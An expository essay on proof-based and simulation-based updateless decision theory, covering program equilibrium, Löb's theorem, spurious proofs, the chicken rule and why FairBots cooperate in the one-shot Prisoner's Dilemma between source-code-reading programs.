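# Proof-Based and Simulation-Based Updateless Decision Theory: What Each Can Prove About Cooperation

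## The Prisoner's Dilemma between programs, and what updateless decision theory leaves open

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice for an agent that is a computer program with access to its own source code. Wei Dai proposed it in 2009 on the web forum LessWrong. A UDT agent compares what would follow logically from each output its algorithm could return. This can include events the agent doesn't cause, such as the behaviour of another copy of the algorithm running elsewhere. Older decision theories have an agent compare the effects its acts would cause, or the evidence they would give.

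Dai did not specify how the agent should work out what follows from each choice. Later researchers have designed agents that do this by searching for mathematical proofs, running other programs, or assigning probabilities. We can compare these designs in a Prisoner's Dilemma that two programs play once, each able to read the other's source code. The programs are short enough that the outcome can be proved for many pairs.

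### The game between people

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players, Row and Column, choose at the same moment whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). The table gives Row's payoff first. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, used the same payoffs.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is one unit better either way, so it strictly dominates cooperating, and the same holds for Column. Each player needs to know only his own payoffs to see this, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry points out. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player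 gains by switching alone. It gives each player 1, while mutual cooperation would give each 2.

Anatol Rapoport argued for cooperation in 1966. Two perfectly rational players in the same position will reason alike and make the same choice, so they will get 2 each if they cooperate or 1 each if they defect, and Row should cooperate. A defender of dominance replies that Row's thinking can't change Column's choice. Instead of debating free will and backwards causation, Howard replaced the people with programs, for which "reasons in the same way" has an exact meaning. Robert Axelrod had already used programs in his tournaments of the repeated game, but Howard also let each program read its opponent's code. He credited that idea to the game theorist Ken Binmore, who had suggested studying players with their own codes written on their foreheads.

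### Programs that read each other

In a program game, each player submits a program that receives the other program's source code as input and returns C or D. The players then receive the payoffs in the table above. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which the strategies are programs, so neither player gains by submitting a different one. Tennenholtz (2004) coined the term in *Program Equilibrium*. Some rule has to ensure that every program returns an answer. Tennenholtz used a programming language without loops, and Howard imposed a time limit.

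The simplest programs ignore their input. CooperateBot always returns C, and DefectBot always returns D. Two DefectBots are a program equilibrium because no program can get more than 1 against DefectBot, so mutual defection is still an equilibrium outcome. A third program returns C if the opponent's source code is identical to its own, and D otherwise. Preston McAfee described it in an unpublished 1984 article, Howard found it independently, and Tennenholtz rediscovered it. Its usual name, CliqueBot, comes from *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014). Two CliqueBots have identical source code, so they both cooperate and get 2 each. A player who submits anything else against CliqueBot gets at most 1, because CliqueBot then defects. Mutual cooperation is therefore also an equilibrium outcome, even though the game lasts a single round.

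Howard's algorithm can recognize a copy of itself without containing its own complete text, which would need another copy inside it, and so on. It consists of an instruction followed by the same instruction in quotation marks, and it checks whether the opponent's text has this form. This technique is called quining, and a proof below uses it again. Howard also worked out the scores for a tournament of five DefectBots and five CliqueBots in which each program plays every other once. Each DefectBot earns 1 in each of its nine matches, for a total of 9. Each CliqueBot earns 2 against each of the other four CliqueBots and 1 against each of the five DefectBots, for a total of 13.

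Howard argued that two otherwise very different programs could compare just the subroutine that handles the Prisoner's Dilemma, rather than the whole program. This was his answer to the objection that two players with the same program are really one player, so no dilemma remains. It is even possible to write two programs, P and Q, that recognise each other but not themselves.

CliqueBot is fragile, because one extra space in either program's text makes the comparison fail, and both programs then defect. Howard had already noticed this problem. His imagined population splits into types that cooperate with their own type and defect against the others, over differences that don't matter to anyone. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, a conversation with Filan, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld gave a plausible example. One author writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate,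 otherwise defect", another writes "if they differ, defect, else cooperate", and the two programs defect against each other. A list of acceptable texts would help a little, but somebody has to draw it up beforehand, so all the reasoning about whom to trust happens outside the program, as Barasz and colleagues complain.

CliqueBot's method of comparing program texts can also support outcomes other than mutual cooperation. Tennenholtz extended it so that each program plays an agreed strategy if all the texts match and punishes otherwise. This supports as an equilibrium any expected payoffs that the players can reach by randomising independently, as long as each player gets at least the payoff the others could hold them to. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that minimum is 1, so there is a program equilibrium in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates 60% of the time, with expected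 payoffs of 1.2 and 2.4. Results of this type, called folk theorems, show which outcomes some pair of programs could sustain, but give no reason to expect one of these outcomes over the rest.

### Why a program can't just run its opponent

The obvious way to fix CliqueBot's sensitivity to the exact text of its opponent's source code is to respond to what the opponent does instead. Let M be the program "run the opponent on my source code and return whatever it returns". M returns C against CooperateBot and D against DefectBot. In these two cases it reciprocates as intended, and extra spaces in the opponent's code don't change the result.

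When M plays against M, the first M simulates the second M reading the first. The simulated M then simulates its own opponent, which is also M, and so on. Each level waits for the level below it, and there is no lowest level, so no level ever returns anything, however much computing power is available.

Even if we ignore the regress and ask only which answers would be consistent, M's answer against itself is undetermined. The answer only has to equal itself, and both C and D satisfy that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same observation about two players who each resolve to imitate the other. (If one imitates and the other does the opposite, no pair of answers is consistent.) So a fix must both stop the computation and determine whether M plays C or D.

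Howard considered capping the simulation at N steps. The program copies the opponent's move if the simulation has produced one by then, and defects otherwise. This stops the regress, but M with a cap can't finish simulating a copy of itself within N steps, because the copy is using its own steps on the same task. Both run out of steps and defect. Giving one of them a larger N doesn't help, because that program then correctly predicts that the other will run out and defect. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, found a better fix, in which the program has a small probability ε of cooperating without simulating anything.

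### Dai's formulation

UDT starts from the agent's choice of output. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) considers an algorithm S that receives an input X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and has to return an output Y. If S returned Z instead, any program that calls S on X as a subroutine would continue from Z. Dai calls these effects the computational consequences of the choice. The logical consequences are a wider class that also includes effects on programs that never call S but call some S′ whose output is logically tied to that of S. S′ can be the same algorithm with an extra space in its text, so the textual difference that defeats CliqueBot need not matter.

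Dai then treats the physical world itself as a program that runs S somewhere inside it, and the agent's preferences as preferences about how that program runs. Since the agent may not know which program the world is, it carries a list P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, together with a utility function u over their joint execution histories E. On input X, the agent returns the Y that maximises

Σ P_Y(E) · u(E),

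where the sum runs over the possible histories and P_Y(E) is the probability of E on the supposition that S returns Y.

Dai's first example, Counterfactual Mugging, shows why the theory is called updateless. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. On heads it asks the agent for $100. On tails it pays the agent $10,000 only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Say the agent starts with $100 and has just seen heads. An agent that updates on heads discards the tails case and keeps its money, but Dai's agent still counts both runs of the world program. It pays, because setting S("heads") to "pay" gives final balances of $0 and $10,100, an average of $5,050, while "refuse" gives $100 in both runs.

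For the Prisoner's Dilemma one world program is enough. Call it U: it runs the agent A on the opponent's code, runs the opponent on A's code, and looks up A's payoff in the table. If A could see every logical consequence of its output, it would face these numbers:

| Opponent | U if A returns C | U if A returns D |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 3 |
| DefectBot | 0 | 1 |
| An exact copy of A | 2 | 1 |
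| CliqueBot (A being some other program) | 0 | 1 |

Rapoport's argument applies in the third row without any appeal to shared rationality, because the two moves are the same computation. In the other rows, the opponent's move does not depend on A's output, so dominance reasoning gives the right answer. This is true even in the last row, because CliqueBot responds only to A's text, which A's choice of output cannot change.

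### From actions to policies

In the 2009 version, the agent picks an output only for the input it received. This fails when two instances receive different inputs and need to coordinate. For example, suppose a world program calls S("1") and S("2"), each of which answers "left" or "right", and returns 10 if the answers differ and 0 if they agree. On input "1", the value of answering "left" depends on what S("2") is, and on input "2", it depends in the same way on S("1"). Neither answer looks better. If both instances break the tie in the same way, say alphabetically, both answer "left" and the program returns 0.

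The remedy is to choose a whole policy, a function from inputs to outputs, and then return its output for the current input. The example has four policies, two of which yield 10. Both instances rank the same four policies and break the tie between the best two in the same way, so they choose the same policy, which gives them different answers. Dai made this change in a February 2010 follow-up, *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy*. A comment under the original post already contained the basic idea. It described a lookup table that the algorithm's creator, given unlimited time, would fill with the best output for every possible input, so that the algorithm could return the entry for X.

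In a program game the input is the opponent's source code, so a policy is a function from source codes to moves. CliqueBot is one such function, and so is FairBot, a program that cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. Neither is an updateless agent, because neither has a utility function, a world program, or any way to compare outcomes. Filan made this point about the code-comparing programs, whose rule is hard-coded and doesn't calculate expected utility. If the payoff for mutual cooperation were changed to 0, two CliqueBots would still cooperate, but a UDT agent playing its copy would defect.

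A theorem about FairBot therefore bears on UDT only if an updateless agent, or the person who designs the entrant, would choose FairBot's policy. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) explicitly distinguish the game between the programs from a higher game between their designers. They study the first by itself, reasoning that designers who can't foresee how a single match will end are hardly in equilibrium with each other. That seems right as a research strategy, but the choice of policy then needs a separate argument, which depends on the opponents the chooser expects.

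The designer's situation can also favor defection. In an example from another comment under Dai's post, two people each build an AI for a series of tests that ends in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma between the AIs, with the source codes hidden. If the designers would rationally defect in their own one-shot game, it seems they should build AIs that defect too.

Suppose an updateless agent that chooses its policy at run time calculates that FairBot's policy is best and follows it exactly. Its opponent still reads the agent's own source code, which includes the world program, the utility function and the search over policies. An opponent that decides by proof then has to prove something about that larger program rather than about FairBot's few lines.

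### Three ways to find out what follows

Dai did not say how to compute the term P_Y(E) in his formula. He assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that gives the agent beliefs about the consequences of each output, and he listed uncertainty about logic and mathematics as an open problem. Limited computing time is only part of the difficulty. A is a deterministic program, so on a given input either "A returns C" or "A returns D" is mathematically false. The agent has to draw sensible conclusions from both suppositions before it knows which is false.

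One answer is proof. The agent searches a formal system for theorems of the form "if A returns C, then U returns 2" and takes the action with the best guaranteed result. Another is simulation, where the agent runs the world program with a candidate output filled in, or runs the opponent, and looks at the result. The answer closest to Dai's formula is probability, where the agent assigns degrees of belief to mathematical statements it hasn't settled. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, similarly sorts programs for this game into those that compare texts, those that search for proofs and those that simulate. Simulation leads to a regress when each program simulates the other. Proof raises the question of what a formal system can establish about programs that search the same system for proofs.

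### What Peano Arithmetic can prove about its own proofs

Peano Arithmetic (PA) is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers with addition and multiplication. A proof in PA is a finite list of lines, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by fixed rules, and a computer can check it. Programs and their runs can be coded as numbers, so PA also has sentences about what programs do, whatever language they are written in.

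Proofs can be coded as numbers too, so we can express the provability of a sentence φ in PA's own language as well as from outside. "PA ⊢ φ" is the outside claim that a PA proof of φ exists. In the notation of *A primer on provability logic*, "□φ" abbreviates the arithmetic sentence "φ is provable in PA", which can itself occur within PA proofs.

PA is sound if everything it proves is true. Mathematicians generally take PA's soundness for granted, and anyone who acts on PA proofs relies on it. But PA can't prove its own soundness unless it is inconsistent, in which case it proves everything. Soundness implies consistency, meaning that PA does not prove a contradiction (written ⊥), and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent.

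The restriction applies even to DefectBot. PA proves in a line or two that DefectBot defects. If PA is consistent, it has no proof that DefectBot cooperates, but it can't prove that no such proof exists. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, so proving that even one sentence has no proof would prove consistency. PA+1, which is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent, can prove that PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Barasz and colleagues call this distinction essential, and one of their cooperating programs depends on it.

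Löb's theorem sharpens the limit. It states that if PA ⊢ □φ → φ, then PA ⊢ φ, where □φ means "φ is provable in PA". PA therefore proves □φ → φ only for the sentences φ that it proves anyway. This is surprising, because the implication means only that if PA proves φ, then φ is true, and one would expect PA to prove that for every φ.

*AI cooperation in practice* gives a puzzle about a program A that searches through all proofs up to some huge length, returning 1 if it finds a proof that A returns 1 and 0 if the search fails. As with the simulator M, both answers look consistent. If we ignore the length limit for now and write φ for "A returns 1", PA proves from A's source code that if φ has a proof, A will find it and return 1, which is □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem φ has a proof, so A finds it and returns 1, whereas simulation would run forever on the same circular question.

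The proof of the theorem needs three facts about □, which hold for any sentences χ and θ:

- (a) If PA ⊢ χ, then PA ⊢ □χ. A proof is a finite object, and checking it is arithmetic that PA can carry out.
- (b) PA ⊢ □(χ → θ) → (□χ → □θ). Given a proof of χ → θ and a proof of χ, put them end to end and add θ.
- (c) PA ⊢ □χ → □□χ. This is fact (a) again, now as a theorem of PA.

The proof also needs a sentence that refers to itself. The arithmetical version of the quining trick gives a sentence ψ that PA proves equivalent to □ψ → φ, so ψ can be read as "if this sentence is provable, then φ". We now assume that PA ⊢ □φ → φ.

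1. PA ⊢ □ψ → □(□ψ → φ), from the equivalence, by (a) and (b).
2. PA ⊢ □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ), by (b) applied to line 1.
3. PA ⊢ □ψ → □φ, because (c) supplies the □□ψ that line 2 asks for.
4. PA ⊢ □ψ → φ, from line 3 and the assumption.
5. PA ⊢ ψ, because line 4 is equivalent to ψ.
6. PA ⊢ □ψ, by (a).
7. PA ⊢ φ, from lines 4 and 6.

Gödel's second theorem is the special case in which φ is ⊥, as Levine notes. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ expresses that PA is consistent, and if PA proves it, then by line 7 PA proves ⊥.

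None of the seven lines assumes that PA is sound. The program in the puzzle doesn't need soundness either, because it returns 1 when it finds the proof, whether or not PA's other theorems are true. Soundness matters when a program acts on a proof about another program. Critch and colleagues use it to show that a program which cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates never gets the payoff of 0. If such a program cooperates, it has found that proof, and if the proof system is sound, the opponent cooperates too.

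## An agent that proves what follows from its own action

The programmer Vladimir Slepnev gave the first precise description of a proof-searching agent in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (Slepnev, 2010), building on ideas from Dai, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Vladimir Nesov. The agent A has access to its own source code and that of the world program U, and must make U return as high a value as possible.

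Neither program takes an input, so A cannot try out different actions by passing them to U, as Nesov pointed out in *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010). U's output is a fixed number, and A can influence it only in the sense that the number follows logically from what A returns. U may also contain unlabelled copies of A, which A has to find by proving that they return what it returns.

Slepnev's agent works in two steps:

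1. Go through all proofs up to some maximum length in a formal system such as PA, and collect every theorem of the form "A()=a implies U()=u", where a is an action and u is a number.
2. Find the theorem with the largest u and return its a.

His example was Newcomb's problem. A predictor puts $1,000 in one box, and puts $1,000,000 in a second box only if it predicts that the agent will take the second box alone. The agent then takes either the second box or both. In the program version, U calls A once to fill the boxes and again to determine the payout. Whatever A's code is, U's code is enough to prove that taking one box implies a payoff of $1,000,000 and taking both implies $1,000. A finds both proofs and takes only the second box.

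It is odd that this works, because "implies" is the ordinary conditional of logic, which is true whenever its premise is false. A returns only one action, so its theorems about any other action have a false premise and could assign that action any payoff. Slepnev's answer was that the theorem A acts on has a true premise, because A makes it true by acting. Suppose the largest payoff A finds is u*, for action a*. A returns a*, so if the formal system is sound, U returns u*. If the search was also long enough to find the correct payoff for every action, u* is at least as large as each of those payoffs. A has therefore done as well as it could, even if some of its other theorems gave arbitrary payoffs.

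The weak point is the maximum proof length. If it is too small, A may miss the proof about its best action, and U's code doesn't specify how large it should be. Slepnev later called the limit a "magic constant". But an agent with no limit would never finish searching through every proof. If it stops once it has one payoff for each action, its choice depends on which proofs it finds first.

### The 5-and-10 problem

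Suppose A can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and U returns the value of the bill A takes. *UDT with known search order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) shows how an agent that knows this can end up taking the five.

This agent has no limit on proof length. It uses a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether a given program ever stops. To find out whether a sentence is provable in PA, A uses the oracle to check whether a program that searches for a proof of it stops. For each action, A tests possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first u for which "if I take this action, U returns u" is provable. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff.

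Suppose A tests the value 5 first for the five-dollar bill and the value 0 first for the ten. Let F be "A takes the 5" and T be "A takes the 10". PA proves the implications we want, F → U()=5 and T → U()=10. But if PA also proves F, it proves that T is false, and then it proves T → U()=0 as well. A proof like this is called spurious because, although it is valid, the implication holds only when A doesn't take the action.

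So does PA prove F? We can find out with Löb's theorem:

1. PA ⊢ A records 5 for the five-dollar bill, because F → U()=5 is provable and A tests 5 first.
2. PA ⊢ □F → □¬T, because A returns only one action.
3. PA ⊢ □F → □(T → U()=0), because a false premise implies anything.
4. PA ⊢ □F → A records 0 for the ten-dollar bill, because A tests 0 first.
5. PA ⊢ □F → F, because A then compares 5 with 0.
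6. PA ⊢ F, by Löb's theorem.

PA is sound, so A takes the 5. The statement "if I take the 10, I get 0" is true, since A doesn't take the 10, and A doesn't take the 10 because it relied on that statement.

Lines 1 and 4 require PA to prove facts about the order in which A tests payoffs, which it can't always do. If the argument worked for every agent, we could swap the two bills and also prove that A takes the 10, which would make PA inconsistent. Benson-Tilsen concludes that it can be dangerous for an agent to know its own search order. Slepnev's 2010 agent avoids the problem if its limit is long enough, because it keeps searching after it finds the 0, finds the 10 for the same action, and uses the larger number.

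Agents that use probabilities can go wrong in a similar way, as a commenter under Slepnev's 2010 post noticed. Suppose U returns 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. A module that assigns 99% probability to "action 1 implies 1" and to "action 2 implies 5" will make the agent choose action 2. Both statements then turn out to be true, so we can't detect the fault by checking how much probability the module gives to false statements.

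### A proof that brings about its own conclusion

Benja Fallenstein was the first to point out that spurious proofs are a problem for UDT. Slepnev wrote a concrete program to illustrate the problem in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012). In this example, a separate program Q supplies a proof to A, which only has to check it.

U returns 5 if A returns 1, and 10 otherwise. A accepts a proof if it is valid and establishes, for some action a and payoff u, that

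- if A returns a, then U returns u, and
- if A doesn't return a, then U returns at most u.

A then returns a. If the proof fails the check, A chooses in some other way. The test looks strict because the second condition seems to guarantee that no other action is better.

Let X be the statement "if A returns 1, then U returns 5, and if A doesn't return 1, then U returns at most 5". Q searches through all proofs until it finds one of X, then passes it to A. (X and Q refer to each other, which quining allows.) Suppose X has a proof. Q finds it, A accepts it and returns 1, and U returns 5. Both halves of X are then true, the second because its premise is false. PA can carry out this reasoning, so PA ⊢ □X → X, and by Löb's theorem PA ⊢ X. Q therefore finds a proof, and A gets 5 when it could have gotten 10.

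A checked the proof correctly. A proof searcher that supplies only valid proofs can still lead the agent to a bad action by choosing the wrong one. Q was built to do this, but Slepnev thought it could also happen by accident. Suppose U runs a long computation before it returns the 10. The genuine proof that the other action is better must account for that computation, which makes it longer, while the spurious proof can skip it. A searcher designed to look first at actions with short proofs might then supply the spurious one. If the long computation ended in 0 instead of 10, the same spurious proof would lead A to the right action for the wrong reason.

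### The chicken rule

Nesov had found a remedy in the spring of 2011, which was to perform at once any action that leads to a contradiction. That December, Slepnev published a version with an oracle, which he credited to Nesov and himself, in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). Let S be the formal system, for example PA. The agent does the following:

1. For each action a in turn, ask the oracle whether S proves A()≠a. If it does, return a immediately.
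2. For each action a, find a payoff u such that S proves A()=a → U()=u. If there is no such u for some action, give up without an answer.
3. Return the action with the highest u.

Step 1 is the chicken rule, or "playing chicken with the universe". It prevents S from proving which action A takes, as long as S is sound and A has at least two available actions.

Suppose S proves A()≠a for some action a. Then in step 1, A reaches an action that S proves it won't take, either a or an earlier one, and takes it. S has proved something false, so a sound S never proves that A won't take a particular action. It also can't prove that A takes a particular action, because it could then prove that A doesn't take the others.

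Slepnev at first wrote that a proof in S that A()≠a would make S inconsistent, and a reader corrected this to "unsound". The original claim is right for the action that A checks first. If S proves A()≠a for that action, S can also verify that this proof exists and that A therefore returns a, which is a contradiction. For a later action, S would also need to prove that the sentences A checked earlier have no proof, which a consistent system can't do. For example, adding to PA the axiom that PA is inconsistent gives a system that is consistent but unsound. It proves that every sentence is provable, and so that A takes whichever action it checks first. If there are two actions, A finds a proof that it won't take the second, and so takes the second regardless of the payoff.

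If S is sound, the 5-and-10 problem disappears. S still proves T → U()=10 from the code of U. If it also proved T → U()=0, it could combine the two to prove that A doesn't take the 10, and we have just seen that S has no such proof. S therefore proves exactly one payoff for each bill, and A takes the 10. Step 1 has to be in the code, even though it never takes effect.

We have now proved that A takes the 10, but S can't prove this, even though A is still deterministic. The two results are consistent because our proof assumes that S is sound, which S can't prove about itself. If S is PA, then ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, can prove what A does.

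### What "optimal" means here

The same argument works for any U. If S is sound and proves some payoff for every action, it proves only one payoff for each. A returns the action with the highest proved payoff and, because S is sound, receives that payoff. Slepnev calls the agent optimal in the sense that it takes whatever action S proves to be best, if there is one.

If S leaves even one action's payoff undecided, the agent has no answer. A reader suggested treating such a payoff as 0. Slepnev agreed that this would work as a program but didn't want to call the result optimal, because these cases often come up in games between non-identical players.

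Optimality relative to S can also differ from what we would ordinarily call the best action. Suppose U pays 5 for action 2. For action 1 it pays 10, unless S proves that A won't take action 1, in which case it pays 0. A sound S proves no such thing, and a program that simply returned 1 would get 10. The chicken-rule agent returns 2 and gets 5. To see why, let θ be "if A returns 1, then U returns 0", and suppose that θ is provable and A returns 1. There are two cases:

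- If A returned 1 in step 1, then S proves that A won't take action 1, so U pays 0.
- If A got past step 1, the only provable payoff for action 1 is 0, against 5 for action 2. A would have returned 2, so this case is impossible.

Either way θ holds, so S proves □θ → θ, and by Löb's theorem it proves θ. A then compares 0 with 5. S proves that A takes action 1 only if the rule that protects A from spurious proofs makes it do so, and U penalizes action 1 in exactly that case.

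Slepnev hoped that his agent would handle all "fair" problems, where the payoff depends only on the action the agent takes. This example isn't fair, because U also depends on what S can prove about A. He gave no strong argument that his agent can solve exactly the fair problems.

### Replacing the oracle with a length limit

No real computer has a halting oracle, but *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (Nesov, 2012) gives a version of the chicken rule that an ordinary program can run. A goes through proofs in order of length. Let L be a length by which A is sure to have found the intended proofs, which are based on how U works. A will have decided by then, so only spurious proofs of length L or less can mislead it.

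Before deciding, A searches all proofs up to length M, somewhat larger than L, for a proof that it won't take some action. If it finds one, it takes that action. Suppose there were a spurious proof of T → U()=0 of length at most L. Joining it to the intended proof of T → U()=10 would give a proof, at most slightly longer than 2L, that A doesn't take the 10. If M is large enough to include that proof, the chicken rule would make A falsify a theorem of S. A sound S has no false theorems, so no such spurious proof exists.

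The guarantee for A's choice is the same as before, but S can now prove what A does, because this A halts after finitely many steps and a proof in S can trace the whole run. The chicken rule only ensures that S has no proof of length M or less that A won't take a given action.

A also has to know L, or at least an upper bound for it, so it again depends on a magic constant. A commenter added that because the threshold is part of A's code, raising it might lengthen the proofs it is meant to cover. Nesov agreed that this was possible. It could happen when the proofs have to use the details of A's code, for instance to show that a differently written program is equivalent to A, but it doesn't happen in Newcomb's problem or the 5-and-10 problem, where the intended proofs don't use those details.

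Slepnev also tried to design an agent without the oracle or the fixed limit, in *A model of UDT without proof limits* (2012). This agent fails on problems whose spurious proofs are exponentially shorter than the intended ones. He expected that someone could construct such a problem, though he hadn't found one yet.

### Objections to the oracle and the chicken rule

One commenter on the 2011 model thought that the oracle was logically impossible, not just unavailable, because a program could query the oracle about what it will do and then do the opposite. Slepnev replied that A queries the oracle about whether a search for a proof in S will ever succeed. That search is an ordinary program, and A never queries the oracle about whether A, or any other program that uses the oracle, will halt. If a program is written to do the opposite of the oracle's answer, S can't prove what the program does,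 which is harmless.

The oracle is still something nobody can build. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, call this "forgivable" because they want a definition of the best action, not a practical algorithm. Slepnev took the same view. I find this reply convincing only for

 the question of what the best action is. For what a real program would do, Nesov's version with a length limit is the better answer. Slepnev's slides, *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals*, mention another way out, which is to rewrite the agent in provability logic, where a computer can decide every question of provability.

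The chicken rule has drawn more criticism. Benson-Tilsen finds it unsatisfactory for an agent to deliberately sabotage its self-knowledge, and doubts whether an agent able to edit its own code would keep the rule. The rule is also hard to adapt to probabilities. In the obvious version, the agent immediately takes any action that has probability 0, but in one framework this may only raise the probability of such actions to an infinitesimal.

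A commenter on the 2011 model proposed leaving the rule out and having A ignore any action that S proves A won't take, then choose the best of the rest. Another replied that this makes A a fatalist, because if S proves that A takes the 5, A takes it regardless of the payoffs. A different proposal was to suppose that A acts at random with a tiny probability, so that no action is impossible. Slepnev objected that all copies of A would have to make the same random choices, which isn't realistic in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

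Benson-Tilsen also proves a result in favour of the chicken rule. The agent from the 5-and-10 problem tests payoffs in a known order. If its designer knows only which actions and payoffs are possible, the only order that guarantees the best action is to test the highest possible payoff first, for every action. This works for much the same reason as the chicken rule. If S proved that A won't take some action, A would record the highest payoff for it and end up taking an action whose recorded payoff is false. So for this class of agents, something like the chicken rule is unavoidable, however artificial it looks.

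*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* calls the rule "a hack" and argues that spurious proofs can get around it. Suppose an agent always pictures a number just before choosing it. From a brain scan, we might prove that it will picture only 5, without first proving what it will choose. Taking the 10 would require picturing 10, so assuming that the agent takes the 10 leads to a contradiction, from which anything follows. But the same two facts also prove that the agent won't take the 10. With an oracle, the chicken rule covers this sentence because it covers every provable sentence, however roundabout the proof. The objection does apply to an agent with a length limit, if the combined proof is too long for it to check. The post is also right in its broader complaint that the rule blocks one kind of contradiction without specifying what "if I took the 10" should mean.

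### Other programs as opponents

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Slepnev's 2011 proof also works for two identical agents with the same payoffs, since S can prove that their moves are equal. He had no good solution for players with different programs. Suppose A's opponent B also searches for the action with the best proved payoff. To predict that B cooperates, A has to prove that B won't find a proof of a higher payoff for defecting. That amounts to proving that B's formal system is consistent, which A can't do if it uses the same system.

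Soares and Fallenstein show that spurious proofs also reappear when judging another program's actions. In their example, the actions High, Med and Low have payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, and the program being judged always returns Low. PA proves that the program doesn't return Med, and so also proves that if it returned Med it would get 3. A procedure that looks for a proof of the best payoff and considers Med before High will identify Med as the program's best action. A's chicken rule doesn't help because it doesn't make another program's action unprovable.

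## FairBot and PrudentBot, which cooperate on proof

Slepnev's agent runs into trouble against differently written opponents because it has to prove what follows from each of its own actions. FairBot needs only one proof, and that proof is about the opponent. When FairBot plays X, it follows this rule:

- If PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, return C.
- Otherwise, return D.

Slepnev described a version of this program in 2010 and later proved that two copies of it cooperate. Barasz and colleagues built a general theory around it, starting at a workshop that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley held in April 2013.

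In *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (a shorter account of the same work), LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues give each program a provability oracle like the one in Slepnev's 2011 model. All the programs below have such an oracle, but real programs would need a limit on proof length.

### Why two FairBots cooperate

Let φ be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". FairBot's source code implies that PA ⊢ □φ → φ, as with the earlier program that searches for a proof of its own output. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ φ, so both FairBots cooperate and each gets 2.

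This proof relies on both players being the same program, but Barasz and colleagues also give one that doesn't. Let FB₁ and FB₂ be two implementations of FairBot, let A be "FB₁ cooperates with FB₂", and let B be "FB₂ cooperates with FB₁".

1. PA ⊢ □A → B and PA ⊢ □B → A, from the two source codes.
2. PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → □A ∧ □B, because a proof of "A and B" gives a proof of each.
3. PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → A ∧ B, from lines 1 and 2.
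4. PA ⊢ A ∧ B, by Löb's theorem.

Two copies of FairBot cooperate rather than defect because FairBot defects by default and cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates. The result is reversed for a program that cooperates unless PA proves that its opponent defects. Let δ be the statement "this program defects against its copy". The program defects if PA proves δ, so PA ⊢ □δ → δ. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ δ, so both copies defect even though their default is to cooperate.

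FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, so if PA is sound, FairBot is unexploitable, meaning that it never cooperates while its opponent defects. Consistency alone would not guarantee this. For example, PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent is a consistent but unsound system. A FairBot that searches for proofs in this system can be exploited by an opponent that cooperates if PA proves a contradiction and defects otherwise. The opponent defects because PA is consistent, but the unsound system proves that the opponent cooperates, so this FairBot cooperates and gets 0.

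If the proof system is sound, no program can get 3 by defecting against FairBot, so 2 is the most any program can get against it. A pair of FairBots is therefore a program equilibrium.

There is also a shorter proof of cooperation. Andrew Critch, in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, uses a lemma that he credits to James Payor. The corresponding bot cooperates with X if PA proves "if PA proves that I cooperate with X, then X cooperates with me". If φ now means that this bot cooperates with its copy, its code gives φ ↔ □(□φ → φ). The proof goes as follows, with each line a theorem of PA:

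1. φ → (□φ → φ), which is true of any sentence.
2. □φ → □(□φ → φ), because PA can turn a proof of φ into a proof of □φ → φ by line 1.
3. □(□φ → φ) → φ, from the bot's code.
4. □φ → φ, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□φ → φ), because line 4 has a proof.
6. φ, from lines 3 and 5.

Critch's approach does not need a sentence like the ψ in the proof of Löb's theorem. He counts about 6 lines of logic for his approach, compared with about 18 for proving Löb's theorem and then applying it.

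*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, from March 2026, treats Payor's condition as defining a new kind of FairBot. *Is there only one FairBot?* later pointed out that this bot is equivalent to the original. To see why, let p be "I cooperate with X" and q be "X cooperates with me", so that p ↔ □(□p → q). If q has a proof, then so does □p → q, and p holds. Conversely, if p holds, then □p → q has a proof. PA can verify that proof, so it proves p and therefore also □p. Combining □p with □p → q gives a proof of q. So the bot cooperates exactly when PA proves that X cooperates, which is FairBot's rule.

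### FairBots from different authors

Howard wrote his version of CliqueBot in BASIC, and McAfee wrote his as a formula in the mathematical theory of computable functions. LaVictoire and colleagues note that the two programs would defect against each other, even if an interpreter let each read the other. But a FairBot in BASIC would cooperate with a FairBot in McAfee's notation. The four-line proof uses only the facts in line 1, which hold for any program that PA can prove follows FairBot's rule, regardless of its spacing, comments or variable names.

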